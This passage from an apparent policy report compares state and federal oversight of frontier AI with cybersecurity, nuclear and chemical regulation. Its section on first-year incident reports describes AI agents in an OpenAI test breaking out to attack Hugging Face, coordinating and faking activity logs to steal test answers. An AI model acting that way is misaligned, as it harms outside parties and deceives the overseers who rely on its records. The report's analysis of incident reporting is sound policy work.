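A clearance would be of little use to an office with nobody able to interpret the results. Ziosi says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The careers of three people who worked on that guide to SB 53 illustrate the problem. Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide and had once doubted that California could recruit people with such skills, has gone to OpenAI. Three careers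 prove little, but California has at least been able to hire someone with relevant expertise.

California hopes to get more of this expertise from outside. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess models for safety. Newsom also asked his officials to consider requiring large developers to let these organizations work inside their laboratories.

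That would improve access to models more than access to classified information. Obama's order allows a state's contractors to receive classified information under the federal programme that covers defence contractors, so California could use a testing firm that already had cleared staff. The firm would still need federal permission to see the NSA's tests. If California makes outside testing compulsory, a simple agreement with the NSA might help more than dozens of clearances. The agency could tell the state whether a model had crossed its threshold without revealing the test questions.

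### What California can tell Washington

State officials may know things that federal agencies don't. Federal agencies test models only under agreements with developers, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California, which may pass the reports to the federal government. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused a death, California could alert CAISI even if the developer had never agreed to federal tests.

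Information that a developer gives California about its own model is also not ordinarily classified. Obama's order covers only information that the federal government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. A company's account of how its model escaped from a test environment normally doesn't fit that definition, unless the company has included federal secrets. The state can therefore collect a great deal of evidence about dangerous models without asking the federal government for it.

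California may eventually collect less of this information if it lets developers report under an equivalent federal standard instead. Unlike New York's act, SB 53 does not require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports, so California would be wise to ask for copies before it stops requiring its own reports.

### The first year of incident reports

Starting in 2027, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. There are no official figures yet on how many reports the state has received, and the best evidence comes from an incident that OpenAI did not have to report.

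During an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents found a software flaw, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

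Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division in the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, a legal research group, agreed that the attack did not fit three of the act's four kinds of incident. It was less sure about the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

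Snow's conclusion is debatable. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them falsify its records. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers can argue both points from the act and the published facts.

The wording of SB 53 itself kept California from getting a report on the most serious incident of the law's first year. Newsom has since asked officials to look at a broader definition that would cover incidents like this one, and OpenAI has also called for a stronger SB 53.

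OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. It let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what happened between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A state with power to demand the records could have investigated both. California's Attorney General has opened an investigation, which may show how much the state can find out with its existing powers.

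The year also gave some reason to doubt the state's supervision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Officials should be able to answer at least part of that question by checking what developers have published, which requires no classified information. If they hadn't done so after seven months, they may have lacked staff or urgency.

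### Secrecy as a reason for state disclosure laws

Federal testers may know more than the states, but they have been sharing less with the public. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI and its British counterpart later published their assessment of China's Kimi K3, so any such order evidently did not stop all publication about foreign models.

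There can be good reasons for this silence. If officials reported that an American model was unusually good at breaking into power grids, foreign spies would learn which weights to steal. But a hospital deciding whether to repair its software this week, or a voter deciding whether developers need stricter rules, needs to know roughly what these models can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes results from AI solely because they trust an institution, without evidence that others can verify.

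State disclosure laws supply some of that evidence, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments regardless of what CAISI releases. Companies can also disclose risks without a government order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that its coming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold, because the company thought the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement gave the public a useful warning without explaining how to carry out an attack.

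The weakness of this approach is that developers write the reports themselves. A company can choose tests that its model is likely to pass, and readers can't compare the results with the NSA's. Independent testing would help, even if the testers used only public questions. Federal officials could also tell a state in confidence when a developer's published account was badly wrong, without revealing how they knew.

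## How have states regulated cybersecurity alongside federal security agencies?

Cybersecurity is the closest working precedent for state rules on frontier AI. Foreign governments attack private companies, and federal agencies hold most of the intelligence about the attackers, but states still regulate the companies' defences. In March 2016, federal prosecutors charged seven Iranians employed by firms linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The seven had allegedly flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly in finance, with so much traffic that customers could not use them. A year later, New York introduced its own cybersecurity rule for financial companies.

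### New York's rule for financial companies

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates cybersecurity through a rule called Part 500 (23 NYCRR Part 500). The rule first applied in March 2017 and came fully into effect two years later, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023). NYDFS began the text by naming nation-states and terrorist organizations, alongside criminals, as threats to financial systems. The state therefore gave foreign attacks as a reason to regulate, and the rule is still in force.

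Part 500 covers companies that need a licence or similar permission under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. It does not cover federally chartered banks, such as Bank of America. Covered companies must assess their risks, put someone in charge of information security, control who can access sensitive data, test their defences and check their suppliers. Unlike the state frontier AI laws, Part 500 sets minimum requirements that a company cannot drop by rewriting its own policy.

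NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) made the rule stricter and confirmed that it applies to companies that other government agencies also regulate. The chief executive and the head of security must now certify each year that the company complies. Companies must also keep an inventory of their systems and require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, in more situations. The largest companies must have independent audits. The law firm Alston & Bird (2023) called many of the changes onerous.

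A company must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened. The 72 hours can start when the company's technicians confirm a break-in or when a supplier tells the company about one, according to *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, Big I New York's guide for insurance agents. A company that pays extortionists must tell the department within 24 hours. Within 30 days it must also explain why it paid and how it checked that the payment complied with federal sanctions, which forbid payments to some foreign hackers. New York thus asks companies about their compliance with a federal national security programme but leaves enforcement of the sanctions to the Treasury.

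### Penalties under Part 500

New York enforces these duties. In 2021 Residential Mortgage Services agreed to pay $1.5 million after state examiners found a breach it had never reported. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021) also describes charges that a company falsely certified its compliance three years in a row despite knowing of serious gaps.

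Healthplex, a dental insurer, paid $2 million in August 2025 for not requiring a second proof of identity for its email system and for waiting more than four months to report a phishing attack, according to Willkie (2025). That October, eight car insurers agreed to pay more than $19 million in total to settle a joint investigation by the department and the state Attorney General. Intruders had used the insurers' online quote forms to collect driver's licence numbers and dates of birth, as Orrick (2025) reports. In April 2026, two Delta Dental companies settled for $2.25 million over incident reporting and other failures, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026).

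State investigators did not need classified intelligence for any of this. They could check whether Healthplex had protected its email and when it filed its report without knowing who sent the phishing message. But we can't tell from the settlements whether Part 500 has made breaches rarer, because the department mostly punishes companies after a breach has exposed their failings. Finding out would require comparing covered companies with similar ones outside the rule.

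NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024) lists rules modelled on Part 500, including the federal Safeguards Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces against many lenders and other financial companies. The list also includes model laws that other states can adopt for insurers and nonbank financial companies. The department has an interest in claiming this influence, but the sequence resembles the one in AI, where federal drafters borrowed SB 53's transparency provisions.

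### The SolarWinds intrusion

The best test of Part 500 against a foreign intelligence service began on 13 December 2020, when the public learned that intruders had hidden a secret way into victims' networks inside updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. Thousands of companies and government agencies had installed it. The intruders, reportedly linked to Russian intelligence, then compromised information at at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

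CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion, but it has no such power over private insurers and banks. The state regulates those companies, and its department alerted them to the compromise. The alert was backed by a duty to report attacks, including some unsuccessful ones, as Arnold & Porter (2021) explains. The department then followed up on how the affected companies had responded.

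NYDFS warned in its *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack and Institutions' Response* (2021) that a cyberattack could cause the next great financial crisis, but it found that the intruders had not actively exploited the network of any company it regulates. Of the companies that reported, 94 percent had removed the vulnerabilities within three days of the announcement, though some were slow to install routine security updates, according to Finextra's *NYDFS SolarWinds hack is a harbinger of the next big financial crisis*.

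Part 500 deserves only some of the credit. The intruders had been inside victims' networks for months before anyone noticed, so they may have been more interested in other targets. The three-day figure shows how quickly companies acted on a public warning, and many would have done so without a regulator. Still, the department did not need to know which Russian agency was responsible to find out which of its companies were exposed and press the slow ones to act. Federal agencies had better intelligence, but FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation first, while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools.

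### The same department and the RAISE Act

From January 2027, NYDFS will also administer the RAISE Act, which gives it authority over developers outside finance, as Alston & Bird note. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to pay fees that cover the new office's operating costs. The fees partly address the doubt about whether states can afford AI regulators, though they don't increase the supply of experts.

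The department has useful experience from cybersecurity, where it says it has investigated hundreds of incidents. Its staff know how to handle confidential reports and notice when a company is late. Judging a model's dangers takes a different skill, but the act mostly leaves that judgment to developers.

The two sets of rules treat similar thefts differently. A New York insurer must tell the department within 72 hours if thieves copy its customer files, but a developer whose frontier model weights are copied does not have to report the theft if nobody is hurt.

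### Breach-notification laws

Every state also has a breach-notification law, which requires organizations to tell people when someone has stolen certain personal information about them. These laws apply no matter who stole the data, including a foreign military. The first, California's, took effect in 2003, and the last, Alabama's, in 2018. The laws typically cover a name combined with other information, such as a Social Security number or bank details, and many exempt encrypted data. Many states also require organizations to notify the state attorney general.

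Public notice can hinder an investigation because the intruders learn they have been found. California therefore lets a company delay notice if a law enforcement agency determines that notice would impede a criminal investigation. Once the agency decides that it no longer would, the company must notify people promptly. North Carolina's delay clause also expressly covers national and homeland security. These clauses let the FBI have notice delayed in a spying case while the state's law stays in force.

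SB 53 has no law enforcement delay clause for its incident reports, and Part 500 has none for the 72-hour report to the department. SB 53 has less need for one because its reports are confidential, and telling a regulator in private is much less likely to alert an intruder than notifying customers. A delay clause would matter more if a state began requiring public notice of AI incidents.

Researchers have measured the effect of breach laws more directly than that of Part 500. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with those in states that did not yet have one. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by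 data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

That is a modest benefit, and the complaints cover only thefts that people noticed and reported. The complaints are also a poor measure of espionage, since a foreign intelligence service that steals personnel files usually doesn't open credit cards in the victims' names. Still, the result suggests that compulsory disclosure can reduce harm without a state inspecting anyone's computers. Customers who know about a theft can protect themselves, and companies want to avoid the embarrassment of reporting one. Warnings about AI models might help hospitals in the same way, but ordinary people can do much less about a dangerous model than about a stolen card number.

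Breach laws also support the patchwork argument. Congress has considered national replacements many times without passing one, so a company with customers in every state must follow fifty laws with different definitions and deadlines. Many of these laws began as copies of California's and later diverged, and the state frontier AI laws could still diverge in the same way.

### Sharing warnings with Washington

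States rely on federal help for part of this work. CISA sends them warnings, offers them free tools and, with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, provides cybersecurity grants. For more than 20 years, federal money supported the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a nonprofit that collects signs of attack from state and local government networks and warns its other members.

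CISA ended its support for the centre in September 2025, completing a $10 million cut it had announced in March, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). CISA (2025) described the change as a planned end to an agreement and pointed states to its grants and free services. The centre began charging for membership. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the centre had 18,574 members, including every state, when its federal funding ended, and 5,618, including only 21 states, by mid-June 2026.

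Washington State left MS-ISAC because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local bodies lost their shared view of attacks. Kentucky reviewed its programmes and decided that membership wasn't worth the price. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the service, maintains in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that automation has offset any damage to the quality of its warnings. The Center needs to sell memberships, so its assessment is not neutral, but Cybersecurity Dive reports only slight dips in the data the Center collects. The clearer loss is that thousands of towns and school districts no longer receive the warnings.

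Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, told Cybersecurity Dive that "no state can tackle cyber defense alone". He was talking about defending government networks, which is the centre's main job. Regulating companies has depended less on federal money. New York announced its settlements with the eight car insurers two weeks after the centre's federal funding ended.

CISA has also shrunk. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of security companies, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the agency was issuing fewer alerts because it had less money and staff. By September it was close to filling hundreds of vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). If states need federal warnings to regulate AI well, a federal budget cut could make their regulation worse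 even if state law stayed the same.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies will share warnings more readily if the warnings can't later be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or each other. A state that receives such information under the act generally may not use it to punish the company. The act overrides only those state laws that restrict the sharing it authorizes, and leaves state security rules and breach laws in place.

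The act expired on 30 September 2025 for about six weeks and lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The latest extension runs only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal tied to limits on how the federal cybersecurity agency, also called CISA, deals with online speech.

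Daniel hasn't seen much change in how existing partners share information, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones. He wants Congress to renew the act and then update it to cover threats such as the distillation of AI models. Those changes would give a developer clearer legal protection when warning its competitors and the government about a distillation campaign. State AI laws contain no equivalent protection, and a state could not by itself grant immunity from federal antitrust law.

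### CIRCIA and duplicated reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organizations in fields such as energy, finance and information technology to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress fixed those deadlines in the act, so CISA cannot relax them (Byte Back, 2026). CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies must report to CISA.

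New York's 72-hour rule is therefore more than nine years old, while the general federal duty hasn't taken effect yet.

| Duty | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| Part 500, incident | 72 hours after the company determines that it happened | NYDFS |
| Part 500, extortion payment | 24 hours after payment | NYDFS |
| CIRCIA, incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief; not yet in force | CISA |
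| CIRCIA, ransom payment | 24 hours after payment; not yet in force | CISA |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; from January 2027 | Office within NYDFS |

Once the rule takes effect, a New York insurer hit by ransomware will have to file similar reports with CISA and the state. CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it already reports "substantially similar information" to another federal agency within a similar timeframe, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains. That agency must also have an agreement to share the reports with CISA. The exemption does not cover a report that goes only to a state.

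It may not help much with federal duplication either. In its proposed rule, CISA identified no existing requirement that would qualify, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). Companies at CISA's public meetings asked it to align CIRCIA with other federal and state rules, but the agency did not commit to changing the test. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has since said that officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

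Much of the duplication comes from federal rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies. Participants told a Government Accountability Office panel that one incident at a power or water company can lead to several federal reports, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). The federal count doesn't measure how much the states add, because it left out state rules, but it shows that putting the federal government in charge of a subject doesn't guarantee a single regulator or form.

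CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost them $1.4 billion over 11 years. That averages about $400 a year each, but the amount would vary widely because most organizations would rarely file a report and a few would file many. Another form would add little work for a large company with a legal department. The greater burden may come in the first three days of an attack, when the people who understand the intrusion have to explain it to several agencies while still trying to stop it.

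CIRCIA may also apply to frontier developers. The proposed rule would cover larger companies in the information technology sector, and a theft of model weights could plausibly count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. If the final rule keeps those provisions, a developer might have to tell CISA within 72 hours about a theft that none of the state frontier AI laws requires it to report.

A report to CISA would probably not replace one to New York. The RAISE Act lets the state accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own only if that rule is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but CIRCIA is about attacks on computer systems. A developer whose stolen model caused a death might therefore have to report to both agencies within 72 hours. A form that both agencies accepted would save the developer time without either government giving up its authority.

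### How far the comparison holds

Finance is an unusually easy field for states to regulate. States have chartered banks since the eighteenth century, and Congress has largely left insurance to them. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law on financial privacy, expressly lets states give customers more protection than it does. No federal statute has a similar provision for frontier AI, so someone who accepts Part 500 could still argue that New York regulates banks' security partly with Congress's permission.

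Breach-notification laws are a better answer to that argument. They apply to shops, hospitals and software companies that need no state licence, and states passed them without an invitation from Congress. Foreign spies cause some of the breaches these laws cover. If national security automatically excluded the states, as Frazier's theory suggests, it is hard to see how fifty such laws could have operated for years.

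The bigger difference is what the rules protect against. A bank and its regulator both want to keep attackers out. A frontier model can hurt strangers even if nobody breaks into the developer's network, because a customer can misuse it or the model can act on its own. Good network defences are largely public knowledge, and an examiner can judge a bank's defences against published standards, but deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release can depend on classified information.

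| State task in AI | Nearest task in cybersecurity | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Check how a developer protects its weights | Examine a bank's defences | Well; both keep thieves away from valuable files |
| Check that a developer follows its safety framework | Check a company's yearly certification | Well; records can expose a false claim |
| Collect incident reports | Collect 72-hour reports | Fairly well, though AI incidents can be harder to recognize |
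| Decide whether a model may be released | None under Part 500 or breach laws | Badly |

The state frontier AI laws mostly involve the first three tasks. California's proposed safety standards and shutdown powers would involve the fourth, and New York's success with banks is little evidence that a state could do that task well.

Part 500 would also be a useful model for stricter rules on model weights. New York could require large developers to control access, test their defences and certify the results each year, without having to decide how dangerous any model is. Those controls might not stop a determined foreign intelligence service, since even federal agencies failed to keep the SolarWinds intruders out, but they would set a minimum that every large developer had to meet.

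Cyber regulators also get practice that AI regulators lack. NYDFS oversees thousands of companies and regularly receives reports of incidents, most of them far less serious than a disaster. There are only a few large frontier developers, and the state frontier AI laws define reportable incidents narrowly, so an AI regulator could wait years for its first report and then have to deal with a catastrophe. Requiring confidential reports of near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, would let the regulator learn from those incidents before a catastrophe occurs.

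## How is authority shared over nuclear plants and hazardous chemicals?

Terrorists could use a stolen radioactive source or a tank of toxic gas as a weapon, so both matter to national security. Congress has passed laws on both that set out what states may do. It gave a federal agency sole authority over the radiation safety of nuclear reactors but lets states license most other users of radioactive material under federal supervision. It also let states set stricter security rules for chemical plants than the federal ones.

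### The Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear power was a federal monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run nuclear plants under federal licences. States had long regulated electricity companies, and they continued to decide whether new power stations were needed and what the companies could charge. In 1959 Congress added section 274, which lets the federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), transfer some of its authority over radioactive materials to states. The section also preserves states' power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation.

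Courts struck down state rules that intruded on radiation safety. Minnesota limited radioactive releases from a reactor at Monticello more strictly than the federal government did, but a federal appeals court held in 1971 that only the federal government could set such limits. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year.

California had more success with a 1976 law that barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), usually called *Pacific Gas*. The justices wrote that the federal government had "occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers it had ceded to states, so a moratorium based on fear of radiation would have been invalid. But they accepted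 that California's purpose was economic. A plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down, and its customers would still have to pay for it.

Two justices thought a state could refuse new reactors even for safety reasons. Under the majority's approach, a law's validity depends on its purpose, so legislators have a reason to disguise what they want. In 2013 another federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that would have let legislators close the Vermont Yankee reactor. It did so because the record, which included a suggestion to find another word for "safety", showed that legislators were worried about radiation.

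### Lawsuits and uranium mines

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for reactors. Plutonium from the plant contaminated her and her apartment in 1974, and she died in a car crash soon afterwards. Her father sued the company under state law, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

In 1984, the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* that federal law did not preempt a $10 million punitive damages award against the company, even though Oklahoma could not have regulated the plant's radiation safety directly. Congress had given injured people no federal remedy, and when it passed a law on nuclear accident insurance in 1957, it had assumed that they could sue under state law. The dissenters objected that such an award pressures a company to change its safety practices just as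 a fine does. Their point is hard to deny, but the majority thought Congress had knowingly accepted the tension between federal control of safety and state damages awards.

In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court also let a nuclear worker sue her employer under state law. Vera English said the company had punished her for reporting contamination, and she sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Court held that her claim affected radiation safety too indirectly to fall within the field reserved to federal regulation. The decision would be a useful precedent for SB 53's whistleblower protections if Congress ever reserved frontier AI safety to a federal agency.

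In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine uranium at Coles Hill, Virginia, challenged the state's ban on uranium mining. The company argued that only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could regulate radiation hazards, and the federal government supported the company. The Supreme Court upheld the ban six to three, without a majority opinion. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC authority over uranium only after its "removal from its place of deposit in nature", so Congress left mining on private land to the states.

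Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, wanted courts to look at what a state regulates and be wary of asking why. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that Virginia's ban on uranium mining was valid but thought his discussion of motive went too far. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded that the role of a state's purpose remained unsettled.

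Gorsuch also pointed out that under the company's reading, neither the states nor the federal government could protect people from the radiation hazards of mining on private land. Frazier's theory about frontier AI has the same problem. Even the statute in *Virginia Uranium*, which made most of the nuclear industry a federal responsibility, did not exclude the states from the part it left unregulated.

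### States that license radioactive materials

Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and builders use them to check welds for flaws. Thieves could use some of these materials in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radiation with ordinary explosives. States still issue most of the licences. On 17 March 2026 they were responsible for 14,916 of the country's 16,740 licences, or 89 percent, according to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026). California, New York and Illinois together had 3,127 of them.

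These states are called Agreement States because each governor has signed an agreement with the NRC. Indiana became the 41st on 24 September 2026 and took over about 213 licences six days later, according to *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The state now issues the licences, inspects the users and enforces the rules.

Before signing the agreement, the NRC had to find that Indiana's programme would protect the public adequately and was compatible with its own. NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) describes how NRC staff applied 28 criteria covering subjects such as training, inspections and incident reports. Indiana's Department of Homeland Security planned to run the programme with the equivalent of four full-time professional and technical staff, with about 53 licences for each. The state had copied most of the relevant federal rules,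 including those on protecting the most dangerous materials from theft. NRC staff found some inconsistencies but recommended approval after Indiana promised to fix them.

The agreement leaves reactors, uranium enrichment, and imports and exports of nuclear material to the NRC. The agency also keeps its power to issue orders for "the common defense and security", to protect secret nuclear information and to prevent the loss or diversion of material that could fuel a bomb. Governor Mike Braun said the agreement could bring Indiana more reliable and affordable power, but it gives the state no authority over nuclear power plants.

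Teams of federal and state officials review each state programme every four years on average, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States*. They assess staffing, the quality of licensing and inspections, and incident response, and apply the same measures to the NRC's own materials programme. In March 2026 the NRC announced that programmes that perform well could be reviewed less often (NRC, *Agreement State Communications for 2026*, 2026). If a state programme fails to protect the public, the NRC can take back its authority after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, it can suspend the agreement without a hearing if the state has not acted in time.

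States can be short of staff even under federal supervision. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the Agreement States' organization, told the NRC in 2026 that the states' major problems were a lack of staff, training, experts and resources. States have tried to cope by helping one another. They have had decades to train specialists in this field and still don't have enough, which supports OpenAI's worry about scarce specialists.

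States also give up some independence when they sign an agreement with the NRC. President Trump ordered the NRC in 2025 to revise its regulations, and Agreement States will have to update theirs where needed to stay compatible. A state that preferred an old, stricter rule might have to abandon it.

The NRC has transferred more authority to a state even where there is a connection to defence. In April 2026 it let Wyoming regulate the uranium and thorium that companies recover while processing other minerals, such as rare earths. The NRC linked the change to American supply chains for minerals used in defence and advanced technology.

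### Security rules for chemical plants

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to protect plants from attack and theft. By 2023 the country had about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals, and federal officials had classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on subjects such as fences, access and cybersecurity. CISA, which ran the programme, was supposed to inspect these plants every two years and could order a plant to follow its plan.

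Homeland Security at first suggested that its rules could displace stricter state ones. Congress rejected that approach in December 2007 by adding a clause that let states adopt and enforce stricter rules on chemical plant security unless there was an "actual conflict" with the federal law. It kept the clause when it renewed the programme in 2014. A state could therefore require a second fence where federal officials accepted one, but it could not require a plant to do something the federal programme forbade.

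New Jersey acted before Congress. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *New Jersey's Chemical Security Best Practices and Open Questions* recounts that the state has many chemical plants close to large populations and that its legislature had created a task force on "domestic security". In November 2005 the state made its voluntary security practices compulsory for certain plants. Governing reported that 140 plants had to tell officials about their security weaknesses and how they would fix them. The 43 where an attack or accident could do the most harm also had to consider safer materials and processes.

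New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection extended that second duty in 2008 to every plant under the state's law on catastrophic chemical releases, according to its *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010). A water company that stored chlorine gas, for example, might consider using bleach instead, so that an attacker would have no gas to release. Plants must repeat the review every five years or face fines, Insurance Journal (2008) reported. A plant may reject the safer process but must explain its choice. SB 53 likewise leaves much of the response to the company.

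New Jersey openly regulated to prevent terrorism in a field where the federal government had its own anti-terrorism programme. Congress responded by protecting the state's right to set stricter rules than the federal ones.

### After the federal programme lapsed

Congress gave the federal programme only temporary authority, which ran out on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection in the Senate stopped the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul argued that the rules burdened businesses and duplicated other federal programmes. An earlier GAO audit, *Chemical Security* (2021), gives some support to the claim of duplication. It found that at least 550 of the 3,300 plants then covered, or one in six, also came under other federal programmes.

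CISA can no longer inspect chemical plants for security or make them carry out their security plans. It offers voluntary help, but its active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and it has stopped most on-site assessments. Some plants have surely kept their fences and guards, but CISA no longer collects the inspection data that would show how many.

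New Jersey's rules did not depend on the federal programme, so its plants still have duties that similar plants elsewhere may not. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection still offers guidance on complying with the 2005 requirements, according to its *Security at Chemical and Petroleum Facilities*. There is no good measure of how much safer these requirements have made the state.

State rules cannot replace everything that lapsed. A state can require ordinary background checks, but companies cannot search the federal terrorist watchlist themselves. Before the lapse, CISA checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against the watchlist and found 13 who were on it. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 for each person found. That may be worth paying if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, though being on the list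 doesn't prove that any of them was. GAO recommended a voluntary federal option, but Homeland Security did not agree to create one.

### Which model would suit frontier AI?

Congress could copy any of these arrangements, but each would need a new statute, because no federal agency now has general authority over frontier AI safety.

| Model | Who makes the safety rules | What states could do | What Congress would have to provide |
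|---|---|---|---|
| Federal control, as with reactors | A federal agency | Regulate economic matters and, if Congress agrees, hear lawsuits over injuries | A lasting regulator with power over frontier models, and a clear definition of the subject reserved to it |
| Delegated licensing, as with radioactive materials | A federal agency, with compatible state rules | License, inspect and enforce | A federal licensing system, tests for approving state programmes, and power to review them and take authority back |
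| Federal minimum, as with chemical plants | Both governments | Adopt stricter rules unless they actually conflict | Basic federal duties and a clause preserving stricter state rules |

Under the reactor model, the state frontier AI laws would probably lose their main duties. SB 53 is openly about preventing catastrophes, so California could not defend the law's safety framework requirements as economic regulation, the way it defended its nuclear moratorium. States could still decide whether a data centre's electricity costs should fall on other customers. They could probably keep ordinary lawsuits too, but Congress should say so, because *Silkwood* depended on what Congress had assumed about nuclear accidents, and a court might not find the same assumption in an AI statute.

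Federal control makes most sense for decisions that depend on classified evidence, such as whether a model's nuclear knowledge makes it too dangerous to release. It would also prevent states from making conflicting decisions about a model that people use everywhere. The Atomic Energy Act restricts state regulation of reactor safety, but it also gave a federal agency power to license, inspect and shut down reactors, so it does not justify excluding states without a regulator to replace them. An AI statute that blocked state safety rules but relied on voluntary testing by developers would restrict states without providing comparable federal oversight.

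Delegated licensing suits hospitals better than it would suit frontier AI developers. States handle thousands of licences for radioactive materials that mostly stay in one place, so it helps to have inspectors nearby. There are only a few frontier developers, and their products reach the whole country. Reactor operators are also few, and the NRC regulates them itself. If Congress required a licence to release a frontier model, it would have little reason to let states issue it.

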